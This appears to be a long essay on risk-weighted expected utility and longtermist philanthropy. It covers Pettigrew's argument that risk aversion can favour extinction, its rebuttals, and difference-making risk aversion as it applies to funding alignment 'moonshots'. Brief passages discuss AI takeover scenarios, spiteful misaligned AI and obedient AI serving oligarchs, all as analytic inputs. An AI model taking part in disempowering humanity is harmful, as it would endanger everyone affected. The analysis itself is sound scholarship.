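Pettigrew assumes, for the sake of argument, that the happy future is a hundred times as probable as the miserable one. Longtermists often assume a gap like this because average human well-being has risen so much over the past thousand years.

Expected utility clearly favours the Happy Future Fund. A donation raises the probability of the happy future by about 1 in 10 billion, which adds a billion units of expected utility, and the probability of the miserable future by about 1 in a trillion, which subtracts ten million. The net gain is about a billion years of extraordinarily good life. By comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

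### Why mild risk aversion reverses the verdict

The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight under REU is r(0.00001), which is about 3 in 100 million when k = 1.5. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is 1 − r(0.9999999), or about 1.5 in 10 million. Misery therefore has almost five times the weight of happiness, although it is a hundred times less probable. The two utilities are equal in size but opposite in sign, so the future as a whole has a negative REU. Extinction, at 10⁴, is better. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore lowers REU by about 9 million units, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount.

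With a power function, this reversal happens at any k above about 1.41, so moderate risk aversion is enough.

The extra weight on misery contributes little to the reversal of the verdict, which would happen even without it. REU weights the miserable future at one and a half times its probability, but the happy future at only 1/316 of its probability. This discount on unlikely good outcomes causes the reversal, and it also made the moonshot look like a poor lottery ticket to a pessimist. Pettigrew's donor is in effect an extreme pessimist about the best future, since she gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance.

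Preferring extinction requires a strong aversion to risk. Under weighted-linear utility, where an outcome's weight depends on how bad it is, someone with Pettigrew's probabilities would prefer extinction only if she gave a unit of probability of misery more than a hundred times the weight of a unit of probability of happiness. Under REU with k = 1.5, the corresponding ratio is about 470. Someone who considers herself mildly cautious about birdwatching may not think she is that averse to risk.

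### How robust the reversal is

Pettigrew varies several of his assumptions. For the probability of extinction he also tries 1 in 50, which forecasters on Metaculus gave in August 2022, and 1 in 6, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's figure is an estimate for existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. For the power functions that Pettigrew tests, with k at 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead whatever the probability of extinction is, and also if a donation shifts that probability by as little as 1 in 10 million or as much as 1 in 100.

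Changing who counts morally does not help the longtermist much either. Counting animals and sentient AI systems as well as people adds minds to both long futures. If this multiplies all the utilities by the same number, it changes no choice under REU. If the additional minds exist only in the long futures, the Foundation's advantage grows. Pettigrew adds that progress has been uneven, because the well-being of farm animals has plummeted while their numbers have risen.

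The result fails if the happy future is much better than the miserable one is bad. That could be the case if art, science and philosophy have value beyond the pleasure they give and the miserable future contains no corresponding evil. Pettigrew finds that the Foundation is still the better choice if such goods multiply the happy future's utility by 2.5 when k = 1.5, or by 8 when k = 1.6. The actual limits are slightly higher, at about 2.9 and 9. When k = 2, the limit is about 900.

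One might also hold that human existence is good in itself, or that people want humanity to continue. Pettigrew answers that people value human existence for what humans can do with it, which they never do in the miserable future. Likewise, he argues, people want a future that is good on balance, so counting that desire makes the happy future better and the miserable future worse.

His last test lets both charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future there is. This spending multiplies the probability of the mediocre future relative to the miserable one by n, and that of the happy future by 2n. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Foundation soon after n rises above 1. With k = 1.7, the Foundation wins until n is nearly 5. With k = 2, it still wins at n = 9, but by the same arithmetic it falls behind just before n reaches 10. Pettigrew concludes that the ranking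 can become very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion.

The ranking is equally sensitive to the probabilities of the two extreme futures. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund wins if the probability of the happy future is slightly more than 2 in 100,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. It also wins if the probability of the miserable future is below about 4 in 100 million, rather than 10 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate probabilities for the next billion years to within a factor of two or three. Greater risk aversion makes the result only slightly more robust. With k = 2, preventing extinction is again the better choice if the probability of the miserable future is just under 1 in 100 million.

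The shape of r close to zero matters even more. A donor with a power function and a k of 1.54 should prefer the Foundation. The function made of two straight lines matches hers at a 5% chance, but it gives the happy future a weight of 2 in a million, about sixty times its weight at k = 1.5. The happy future then contributes 20 trillion units and the miserable one subtracts about 1 trillion, so the Fund wins easily. A donor can't learn from choices about birds or lives at ordinary odds how much weight she gives to a chance of 1 in 100,000.

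Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. In a 2024 essay in *The Monist*, he challenges longtermists to say which of their assumptions they would give up. He also argues for a stronger version of the argument, in which even a risk-neutral donor must take account of the risk aversion of the people she affects. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's account of value or with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. He remains agnostic and hopes nobody will redirect their donations because of the argument.

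### Reducing misery without ending the future

The model offers only three options, and none of them involves working against the miserable future itself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that this omission matters. A donor who dreads a long miserable future could work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. For the same reduction in the probability of misery, she does better to shift that probability to happy or middling futures than to extinction. This holds whatever her attitude to risk, because the first prospect stochastically dominates the second.

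On Pettigrew's own numbers, a direct project would have to achieve very little to match the Quiet End Foundation. The Foundation lowers the probability of misery by only 1 in a trillion, and does so by raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. With k = 1.5, a project that moved probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one would match the Foundation if it reduced the probability of misery by 6 millionths of its present value. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that such work is more feasible and would probably help people who are alive now.

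One could reply that the causes of misery are hard to remove for good, since they may return at any time in a billion years, whereas extinction removes them permanently. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that trying to hasten extinction could make misery more likely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and the founder of a movement with that aim accepts that it will fail. Any attempt that might succeed would be violent or reckless, and could leave survivors in a damaged and hostile world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example is rushing towards advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without wiping it out.

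A very small effect is enough for this objection to hold. With k = 1.5, the Foundation's advantage disappears if its work adds one unit of probability to the miserable future for every 17 million it adds to extinction. It is hard to imagine a real attempt that would stay below that ratio.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that REU can undermine a common reason for delaying extinction, which is that survivors would have time to learn more and to prevent disasters elsewhere in the cosmos. In their example, there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias and a 70% chance that all become utopias. A dystopian planet has a utility of −100, a utopian one 100 and an extinct one 0. With k = 2, letting one civilisation continue is worth −2, so a risk-averse humanity would rather not take the gamble on any planet. There is one other inhabited planet, and humanity can either end its own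 history now or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation there too.

Ending now has an REU of −2 and waiting has an REU of −15.5, even though waiting seems better because it may allow humanity to avoid a second bad gamble. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are extinct, with probability 0.5. This cuts the weight of the best outcome from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight of the worst only from 0.51 to 0.28. Someone whose concern was to prevent suffering would wait. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the example is a strong reason to reject REU, but it does show that a defender of survival can't assume a risk-averse person will prefer more time and more options.

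### Moonshots that secure survival and moonshots that prevent misery

A moonshot resembles the Happy Future Fund if it makes survival more likely without making it better. Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that an effort to secure a long happy future may produce a long future that isn't happy. Alignment research can have this problem because a method that makes AI systems obey their developers also works for bad developers. In Pettigrew's miserable future, most people might be enslaved to a small oligarchy, which would be hard to remove if it had obedient AI.

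The research might also cause harm directly. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), which sets out a simpler version of Pettigrew's argument, compares AI safety research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to prepare defences against them. Researchers who imagine horrific uses of a technology may produce blueprints for them. If the good and bad effects were equally likely and equally large, such research would have an expected value of zero even for a risk-neutral donor.

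Three moonshots with Pettigrew's utilities and probabilities show how much the destination matters:

| What the moonshot does | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 in 100,000 from extinction to the other three futures in proportion | 1 billion | −9 million |
| Moves 1 in 100,000 from extinction to the mediocre future only | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Moves 1 in a trillion from the miserable future to extinction | 10 million | 15 million |

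A risk-neutral funder would choose the moonshot that keeps the happy future open. A funder with k = 1.5 would pay to avoid that project. Its first choice would be the project that prevents misery, even though that project changes the probabilities ten million times less.

These figures assume that a very good future is extremely unlikely. Most funders of alignment research are more hopeful, and for them a simpler model is more useful. Let the good outcome have a utility of 1 and extinction 0, and let misery be M times as bad as the good outcome is good. Suppose that hard worlds end in extinction unless the moonshot works. A world that it rescues turns out miserable with probability h and good otherwise. For a small moonshot and a power function, the gain in REU is positive when

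h / (1 − h) < sᵏ⁻¹ / M.

With k = 1, the right-hand side is 1/M, so a risk-neutral funder's limit doesn't depend on s. For a risk-averse funder, the limit gets stricter as s falls. With k = 2, the highest acceptable chances of misery in a rescued world are as follows.

| Probability of a good outcome (s) | Misery as bad as the good outcome is good (M = 1) | Misery ten times as bad (M = 10) |
|---|---|---|
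| Any, risk-neutral funder | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.5% |

An optimist can mostly ignore Pettigrew's argument. At s = 0.8 and M = 1, she should reject the moonshot only if nearly half of the worlds it rescues would be miserable, and a risk-neutral funder would reject it at almost the same point. But for someone who is nearly certain of disaster, a 5% chance of misery in a rescued world makes the project worse than nothing. Pettigrew's own donor is an extreme case, with s = 0.00001 and k = 1.5. The project would be worth funding only if h/(1 − h) were below 0.003, but in his model the miserable future is 0.01 times as probable as the happy one, so the donor should reject it.

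The limit on h is less strict if a share c of hard worlds would be miserable even without the moonshot. If h is no greater than c, success makes the good outcome more likely and misery no more likely. The moonshot then stochastically dominates doing nothing, so everyone with an increasing risk function should want it to succeed. If h is greater than c, only the excess counts against the moonshot. At s = 0.05 and M = 1, raising c from zero to 10% raises the limit on h from 4.8% to about 15%.

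The possibility of misery in other scenarios does not change the value of a moonshot that reliably turns extinction into a good outcome. Under REU, the value of the step from extinction to the good outcome depends on the probability of reaching at least the good outcome, and adding an outcome worse than extinction does not change that probability. For k = 2 and q = 0.01, the multiplier is still 1.6 at m = 0.8 and 0.11 at m = 0.05.

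For a moonshot that moves probability out of misery, the multiplier depends on how common misery is, rather than disaster in general. If d is the total probability of misery, a small project has a multiplier of r′(1 − d), which is close to k when misery is rare. This changes the conclusion about the *Plan B* agenda of keeping misaligned AI free of spiteful goals. When extinction was the worst outcome, the agenda had a multiplier of only 0.67 at s = 0.3 if it worked in a tenth of hard worlds. If spiteful AI systems would instead cause a miserable future with a total probability of 0.02, and the agenda would turn a tenth of those futures into extinction, its multiplier is 1.96. Someone much more pessimistic about alignment would get the same multiplier if she gave misery the same probability. If the probability of misery were 0.6, the multiplier would fall to 0.86, because avoiding misery would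 itself be unlikely.

### What hard worlds might contain

Researchers disagree about whether people would survive in a hard world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect everyone to die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that if misaligned AI systems take over, large fractions of people will die but extinction seems unlikely, though it calls the topic very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back rather than let an industrial explosion kill them.

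These are estimates of how many people would die, but the calculation above depends on how the survivors would live. According to Redwood Research, whether a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction should make little difference to what most people do. That is reasonable for a funder who thinks humanity loses nearly all of its potential in a takeover even if people survive. It is less reasonable for a risk-averse funder who thinks survivors might be miserable, since a takeover that spares people could then be the worst outcome. If survivors would lead modest but decent lives, a takeover without extinction is more like Pettigrew's mediocre future.

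AI Impacts asked its survey respondents about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" as a single category, so we cannot tell how many had something worse than extinction in mind. The word "extinction" is also ambiguous. William Kiely objected in *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of an online debate about existential choices, that under the debate's definition a takeover that killed all biological humans would not count as extinction if the AI survived. If such systems can feel pleasure and pain, a long happy or miserable future could follow the death of every human, and a utility of 10⁴ would be badly wrong.

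The figures for h and c are therefore guesses, and a pessimist's verdict can depend entirely on them. For example, a funder with k = 2 might put the chance of a good outcome at 0.05, treat misery as being as bad as the good outcome is good, and expect hard worlds to end in extinction. The moonshot raises REU if she thinks 2% of rescued worlds would be miserable, but lowers it if she thinks 10% would be. The moonshot raises expected utility in both cases, and the gain is only about a sixth smaller at 10% than at 2%.

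## Risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself

Many people who object to moonshots on grounds of caution worry that their money will achieve nothing. That worry concerns the effects of their own grant, whereas REU as applied so far ranks the ways the whole world might go. Hilary Greaves distinguished the two attitudes in her 2018 interview. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) define difference-making risk aversion precisely and argue that it conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean a concern to make the world better.

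### What counts as making a difference

In their opening example, Abdullah and Jacinta are passing a pond when they see a child in danger of drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed to help. Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. This gives her a larger direct causal impact, but the child would have been better off with Abdullah.

In the outcome-comparison sense, the difference an act makes is how much better the outcome is than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. By that measure Jacinta does worse by jumping in than by leaving the rescue to Abdullah, so if she wanted to make a bigger difference, she would not jump in. In a talk also called *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves applies the point to careers. An animal lover who takes a job at a bank and donates half her salary might pay for three workers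 at an animal shelter, which could help more animals than working there herself. Likewise, an alignment researcher can make a larger difference by leaving a project to someone better at it. From here on, "difference" has the outcome-comparison sense.

Even in this sense, wanting to make a difference can lead to strange wishes. Jon hears of a landslide and can join the rescue with almost no sacrifice. If the disaster is severe, his help saves six people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves two and one still dies. If Jon always prefers the world in which he makes a bigger difference, he must hope for the severe disaster. A moonshot's backer with the same preference would have to hope that mainstream methods fail, since only then could she save anyone. Greaves and colleagues give this case little weight, because Jon cannot choose how bad the landslide is. If he could, the harm from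 making it worse would count against the difference he makes. Their main objections concern choices under uncertainty.

### Ranking changes instead of worlds

Rethink Priorities adapts Buchak's rule to this attitude by ranking the changes a person causes. For each state, subtract the value of the world if she does nothing from its value if she acts. Then list these differences from worst to best, d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ dₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of making difference i or one higher on the list. The difference-making REU of the act is

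d₁ + r(P₂)(d₂ − d₁) + r(P₃)(d₃ − d₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(dₙ − dₙ₋₁).

If r(x) = x, this is the expected gain from the act, so a risk-neutral funder gets the same answer whether she thinks about the world or about her own contribution. The answers differ only when she is risk-averse.

With m = 0.8 and q = 0.01, the moonshot has a 0.002 probability of making a difference of 1 (the gap between disaster and the good outcome) and otherwise makes no difference. For r(x) = x², its difference-making REU is 0.002², or 0.000004, while its gain under outcome risk aversion is 0.0032. If the gap is eight billion lives, a funder who is risk-averse about the difference they make values the moonshot as much as saving 32,000 people for certain, compared with 26 million under outcome risk aversion.

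A mainstream project that raises m from 0.8 to 0.802 also has a 0.002 chance of deciding the outcome, and is also worth 0.000004. So the project's value is not low because it is a moonshot. The table compares five projects, each with an expected gain of 0.002, for m = 0.8 and k = 2.

| Project | Value under outcome risk aversion | Value under difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of 0.002 in every state | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
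| Gain of 0.0025 in every world where mainstream methods suffice | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Fallback that adds 0.01 in every hard world | 0.0036 | 0.0004 |
| Mainstream project that raises m by 0.002 | 0.0032 | 0.000004 |
| Moonshot with q = 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.000004 |

Outcome risk aversion ranks the fallback first and the improvement to good worlds last, while difference-making risk aversion ranks projects by how likely they are to have an effect. Difference-making risk aversion therefore gives no reason to prefer mainstream research to a moonshot that is equally likely to avert disaster. If a mainstream project averts disaster in three of a thousand futures and a moonshot does so in two, the mainstream project is better under either attitude, but difference-making risk aversion with k = 2 increases its lead from 1.5 times to 2.25 times.

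The discount is large even for mild risk aversion. With a power function, difference-making REU multiplies the expected gain by 0.002ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.54 for k = 1.1 and 0.03 for k = 1.54. The moonshot can still be the better choice if the stakes are high enough. At the cost per life used earlier, a $10 million grant for mosquito nets saves 2,000 people. With k = 2 and m = 0.8, difference-making REU favors spending the same money on a moonshot if q is above 0.0025. For a risk-neutral funder, the threshold is only about 1 in 800,000.

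Under this rule a pessimist values the moonshot more than an optimist does, whereas outcome risk aversion with k = 2 can reverse that order. At m = 0.05 the moonshot is decisive with probability 0.0095, and its difference-making value is 0.00009. That is more than 20 times its difference-making value at m = 0.8, but less than a tenth of the 0.0010 that outcome risk aversion gives at m = 0.05. If mainstream methods are certain to fail, both rules give r(q), or 0.0001, because nothing good can happen without the moonshot and so the difference it makes equals the value of the world.

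Someone might avoid the discount by counting a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference in itself, an option Rethink Priorities also considers. The moonshot would then be certain to make a difference of 0.002. This is hard to accept for alignment, because whether mainstream methods suffice and whether a new theory is correct depend largely on how machine learning works. The 0.002 mostly reflects the funder's ignorance of those facts. If the theory is wrong, her grant has not lowered the objective chance of catastrophe.

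### Preferring the worse prospect

One objection to difference-making risk aversion is that it can violate stochastic dominance. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss in which the numbers measure how good the world turns out, and x is a small positive amount.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
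| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Options A and C both give an even chance of a world worth 10 or a world worth 20. They differ only in which side of the coin leads to which world, so someone who cares about the world has no reason to prefer one to the other. B is as good as C on heads and better on tails, so B is better than C. Since C is as good as A, a benevolent person should prefer B to A.

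A person who is risk-averse about the difference she makes may choose A, because A guarantees a difference of 10 while B might make none. With k = 2, she values A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4, so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. At x = 19, she chooses an even chance of a total value of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39.

In the two-outcome model, one option dominates another whenever it has a higher s. Difference-making REU puts projects in the right order if all they can do is avert disasters. But real projects sometimes replace one risk with another. Suppose a new training method would avert disaster in four futures out of a thousand, but would cause it in one future where the old method would have worked. It raises s from 0.8 to 0.803. The differences are −1 with probability 0.001, 0 with probability 0.995 and 1 with probability 0.004, so with k = 2 its value is

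−1 + 0.999² + 0.004² ≈ −0.002.

The funder would rather do nothing, and accept a higher chance of disaster, than risk causing one. Outcome risk aversion cannot lead to this choice if r always increases.

A defender can point out that difference-making REU satisfies a weaker condition on an individual's choices. It never recommends an option that is worse in some state and better in none. The failure appears only when someone compares outcomes across states. If the aim is benevolence, this defence seems weak, because a disaster is no better for the people it affects when it happens in a state where the funder was not to blame.

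### How cautious funders can fail together

Two people with this attitude can do worse than a weaker condition for one person would suggest. Rio and Renzo each choose between two interventions, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does a small harm, equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. The two Risky interventions depend on the same chance event in opposite ways, so if both people choose Risky, exactly one of them saves four lives.

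With k = 2, Rio and Renzo each value Risky at 4 × 0.25 = 1 and Safe at 2 − x. If x is below 1, both choose Safe, whatever each expects the other to do, and the result is worth 4 − 2x lives. If both had chosen Risky, they would have been certain to save four lives and do no harm. They can see this in advance and agree that it is better. But by difference-making standards, the one who saved nobody would still wish he had chosen Safe.

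Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about the other. They may both go to the one they like less because each expects the other there, or they may have different beliefs about what will happen at each restaurant. Greaves and colleagues define a stricter kind of failure, strong collective defeat, to exclude these cases. The definition relies on the idea of an equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which nobody would gain by switching alone. Strong collective defeat occurs if people agree on all the probabilities and yet every equilibrium is worse than some other combination in at least one state and no better in any.

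Expected-utility maximisers who share the same utilities and probabilities cannot suffer strong collective defeat. The combination of actions with the highest expected utility is always an equilibrium for them, because nobody can improve on it by switching. Agents who are risk-averse about the difference they make can suffer strong collective defeat, and in the case of Rio and Renzo the cause is neither false beliefs nor poor communication.

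Outcome risk aversion can also face this objection. In another of the paper's examples, Hong is risk-averse about the number of lives saved and Liu is risk-neutral. Because their attitudes differ, they make choices that together save fewer lives than another combination would have, whichever way a coin lands. Greaves and colleagues suggest either that benevolence requires one particular attitude to risk or that the definition should exclude failures caused by differing attitudes. The problem does not arise in the two-outcome model, because all outcome risk-averse funders with an increasing r agree that a higher s is better.

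Alignment research can involve many funders, so small individual discounts can add up to a large loss. Suppose there are 100 moonshots, each with its own funder and a q of 0.01, and that their successes are independent within a hard world. The chance that at least one works there is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.634, so together they raise s from 0.8 to about 0.927. Independence is a generous assumption. If all the moonshots rested on the same idea and succeeded or failed together, s would only reach 0.802.

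With k = 2, the first funder values her moonshot at 0.000004. If the other 99 go ahead, the last funder values hers at about 0.0000005, because another moonshot may already have succeeded. If each could instead save 50,000 people for certain, all 100 would do so, saving five million people in total but giving up an expected billion, counting only people now alive. Under outcome risk aversion with the same k, the last funder would value her moonshot as much as saving about 11 million people for certain, so she would fund it.

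The loss is enormous, but it does not meet the strict definition of collective defeat, because saving the five million is the better choice in the 80% of futures where mainstream methods suffice. Anyone who applies expected utility or REU to outcomes will still think the funders chose badly.

A single foundation that paid for all 100 moonshots and considered their joint effect would value them at 0.127², or about 0.016. That is more than 90 times the sum of the values that separate funders, judging one after another, would assign to the same research. Funders could therefore avoid the problem by being averse to risk in the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the relevant group should then be one such as Rio and Renzo, and not everyone. They suspect that this reasoning leads back to caring about the world as a whole.

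Aversion to ambiguity about one's own difference causes a similar problem, although it need not violate stochastic dominance. In the paper's example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn. Bussaba wins if the ball drawn from hers is black, and Rochana wins if the ball drawn from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so the total number of lives saved is unambiguous. But each may choose the known urn because she knows her own chance of winning there.

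In the previous example with two theories of how hard alignment is, ambiguity aversion gave the moonshot grant an advantage. The same shift in attitude removes that advantage. An ambiguity-averse funder who cares only about the difference she herself makes values the two grants equally and does best to split the money.

### A strategy for people who cannot see the whole

Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities offers two defences in *Difference-Making Risk Aversion* (2024), without claiming that either is decisive. One is that people who ultimately care about the whole world may still do best by focusing on the difference they make. A donor to a malaria charity can make an educated guess about how much good she adds but has no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Clatterbuck compares this to a utilitarian argument for favouring family and friends. People know more about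 the needs of those close to them, so the world may go better if each person looks after their own circle.

This strategy should be judged by its results, and Clatterbuck accepts that it can recommend dominated options. She suggests using it only where that cannot happen. If the good an action does is independent of how the world would have gone without it, an option with a better worst case than another cannot be dominated by that other option. The coin-toss example fails this condition because B does its good on tails, when the world would otherwise be worse.

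A moonshot fails the condition in the same way, since it can help only when mainstream methods have failed. A funder who ignores the background sees a 0.002 chance of success but misses that the success would come only in worlds that would otherwise be lost. Choosing mosquito nets over the moonshot does not violate stochastic dominance, because the nets also make the best worlds slightly better. But ignoring the background still discards the information that gives a cautious person a reason to fund the moonshot.

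Clatterbuck herself explains why the background matters to a risk-averse person. Someone who owes a violent bookmaker $1,000 by tomorrow and has $950 should look for a safe way to get the last $50. If she has only $100, she should probably try a long shot, because small safe gains will not save her. A millionaire should worry less about a $10 bet than someone who has only $100. Difference-making risk aversion ignores these circumstances and evaluates a given bet the same way for all of these people.

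Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that if people are uncertain enough about how good the world is apart from their choice, many options with higher expected value also stochastically dominate their rivals. A preference for small certain gains would then violate dominance far more often than the coin toss suggests. It is unclear how far this applies to alignment, because the argument requires a lot of background uncertainty that is independent of the choice, and much of the uncertainty about the future comes from AI itself.

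### Difference-making as a value in itself

Clatterbuck's other defence is that making a difference may matter apart from how good the world becomes. If so, a donor can reasonably want some of that value for certain instead of gambling for more. One reason making a difference may matter in this way is that it can help make the donor's life meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, while one who backs a moonshot will almost certainly find that her sacrifice changed nothing.

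Greaves and colleagues agree that this probably explains why many people have such preferences, but they question whether the appeal to meaning is coherent. Most donors expect to find meaning in doing good for others. Acting on a preference that works against the good of others is a strange way to find it, and a life of real benevolence seems more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues do not claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong, and their reply is weaker against a donor who admits that she wants some visible achievement of her own and gives the rest of her money elsewhere.

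Clatterbuck replies that people apply the same standard to others. She imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition to the welfare of farmed insects, which Jane thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. Many people would object that Jane has almost certainly wasted the money, and their objection is not about the meaning of their own lives. Clatterbuck also says it would be tragic if humanity spent all its resources preventing an AI apocalypse that was never going to happen.

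Moonshots rate much higher under this version because it applies to what a whole community achieves. The 100 moonshots together have a 12.7% chance of changing the outcome, even though each has at most a 0.2% chance. For k = 2, their joint value is 12.7% of their expected value, whereas a single moonshot's is only 0.2%. The objection about waste still counts against them, since they will probably turn out to have been unnecessary or unsuccessful. But the same is true of most precautions, and few people think a fire station is wasted if there are few fires that year.

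Being the actual cause of something good may also have value. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who drives just as badly but gets home safely. Clatterbuck suggests that people likewise give more credit for causing a good result than for making one more likely. On this view, the funder of a failed moonshot deserves less credit than the funder of a successful one, however similar their decisions were. It is less clear why a funder should choose projects on that basis. If being the cause matters enough, Jacinta has a reason to jump in before Abdullah.

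Clatterbuck's last suggestion is that improvement itself may be valuable. Suppose Tim's life begins miserably and ends happily, Jim's does the reverse, and both contain the same total happiness. Many people think Tim's life is better, and the world might similarly be better for having improved. But improvement is a comparison with the past, while difference-making compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. If improvement over time matters, we can include it in each outcome's utility and apply ordinary REU. A moonshot would then get the usual multiplier for outcome risk aversion, and the discount for probably making no difference would no longer apply.

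### Revised versions

In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) has some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion but rejects the standard version for three reasons. First, it treats one option, usually doing nothing, as special, which is hard to justify for someone who cares only about consequences. Second, it favours inaction, because almost any act might backfire. Even if acting and doing nothing are equally likely to lead to a tornado through some chain of accidents, they may do so in different states of the world, and the rule then gives more weight to the tornadoes that acting causes than to those it prevents. Third, if a person's existing plan is the default, the rule discourages her from changing it.

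These objections are serious for a moonshot. With k = 2, a 2-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster cancels its 0.002 chance of averting one. A funder already committed to the moonshot would also refuse to switch to the mainstream project that raises m to 0.803. The switch would raise s from 0.802 to 0.803, but it would lose the futures that only the moonshot saves, and its difference-making value is about −0.004. If she had started with the mainstream project, she would also refuse to switch to the moonshot.

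St Jules proposes several changes and expects them to work with different accounts of risk aversion. The next table applies four of them to three cases already described. All but the S-shaped utility function use REU with k = 2. The first column gives the sure gain equivalent to the moonshot.

| Version | Value of the moonshot | New training method that raises s to 0.803 | Rio and Renzo, if the harm x is small |
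|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.000004 | Reject | Safe |
| Difference measured both ways | 0.002 | Accept | Risky |
| S-shaped utility of the difference | Below 0.002, depending on scale | Accept | Safe |
| States sorted by outcome | 0.000004 | Accept | Safe |
| Every option as the default in turn | 0.002 | Accept | Risky |

To measure the difference both ways, one evaluates the moonshot relative to doing nothing, then doing nothing relative to the moonshot, and subtracts the second result from the first. Relative to the moonshot, doing nothing has a 0.002 chance of a catastrophic loss, and a risk-averse rule gives that loss extra weight. With k = 2, this extra weight exactly offsets the discount on the moonshot's possible gain. The rule then agrees with expected utility in every choice, so it avoids the objections about dominance, inaction and collective defeat, but only because it is no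 longer risk-averse. At other values of k the offset is not exact, and the moonshot is worth about 77% of its expected gain at k = 1.5 and 150% at k = 3.

An S-shaped utility function, such as the arctangent, gives less than proportional weight to both large gains and large losses. A small chance of backfiring therefore no longer outweighs a much larger chance of success. The moonshot's value depends on where the function starts to flatten. If the utility of saving n lives is arctan(n/1,000,000), the moonshot is worth about as much as saving 3,100 lives for certain. With a billion in place of a million, that figure rises to about 2.9 million. An agent using this version can still choose option A over B in the coin toss, so the objection from dominance still applies.

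Sorting the states deals with dominance directly. One pairs the worst outcome of the act with the worst outcome of doing nothing, then the next worst, and so on, before calculating the differences. The new training method then adds three good futures in a thousand, and the one disaster it causes no longer counts as a separate loss. But sorting does not help the moonshot, which causes no disasters and has the same 0.002 chance of making a difference as before. According to *Better difference-making views*, this version also loses some of the original idea's appeal, because the differences are no longer the ones the act would make in any actual state. It also makes a choice depend on the welfare of beings whom the act cannot affect.

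All three of these versions still compare options with a default. To avoid that, St Jules considers letting each option serve as the default in turn and adding up the results. He compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. When the long shot is the default, the sure option looks extremely risky because it gives up that chance. He finds that the long shot comes out ahead, and guesses that this holds for any concave utility function. Under REU, the answer depends on k. If the long shot and the sure gain are equal in expectation, they tie at k = 2, the sure gain comes out ahead at lower values, and the long shot comes out ahead at higher ones.

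The drawback of this approach is that adding a third option can change the ranking of the first two. A funder might prefer the moonshot to the nets until someone offers her a mainstream project, and then prefer the nets, even though she has learned nothing new about either. The result can also depend on how she counts her options, such as whether she treats two nearly identical grants to the same laboratory as one option or two.

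## What numerical models of risk-averse giving have found

The projects compared so far are invented and described by one or two numbers each. In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities built a larger model that compares work on existential risk with charities under several kinds of risk aversion. The choice between saving 10 people for certain and perhaps saving 1,000 comes from her study. She did not model alignment research separately, but she included one risky and one conservative project to reduce existential risk, which roughly correspond to a moonshot and a mainstream project.

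### The projects and the inputs

The risky project is less likely than the conservative one to have any effect, and any effect it has is less certain to be good. It is still worth more in expectation because it changes the risk by more when it works. Duffy evaluated both projects under two assumptions about how long the benefit of averting a catastrophe lasts: 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term version, and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term version.

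The rival causes include mosquito nets, campaigns to get hens out of battery cages, and a hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia in the water of shrimp farms. Duffy measured their benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost, and converted animal suffering into human equivalents. Nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000. The shrimp programme would avert about 1,500 in expectation, but she put the chance that shrimp can suffer at only 40% on average, compared with about 90% for hens.

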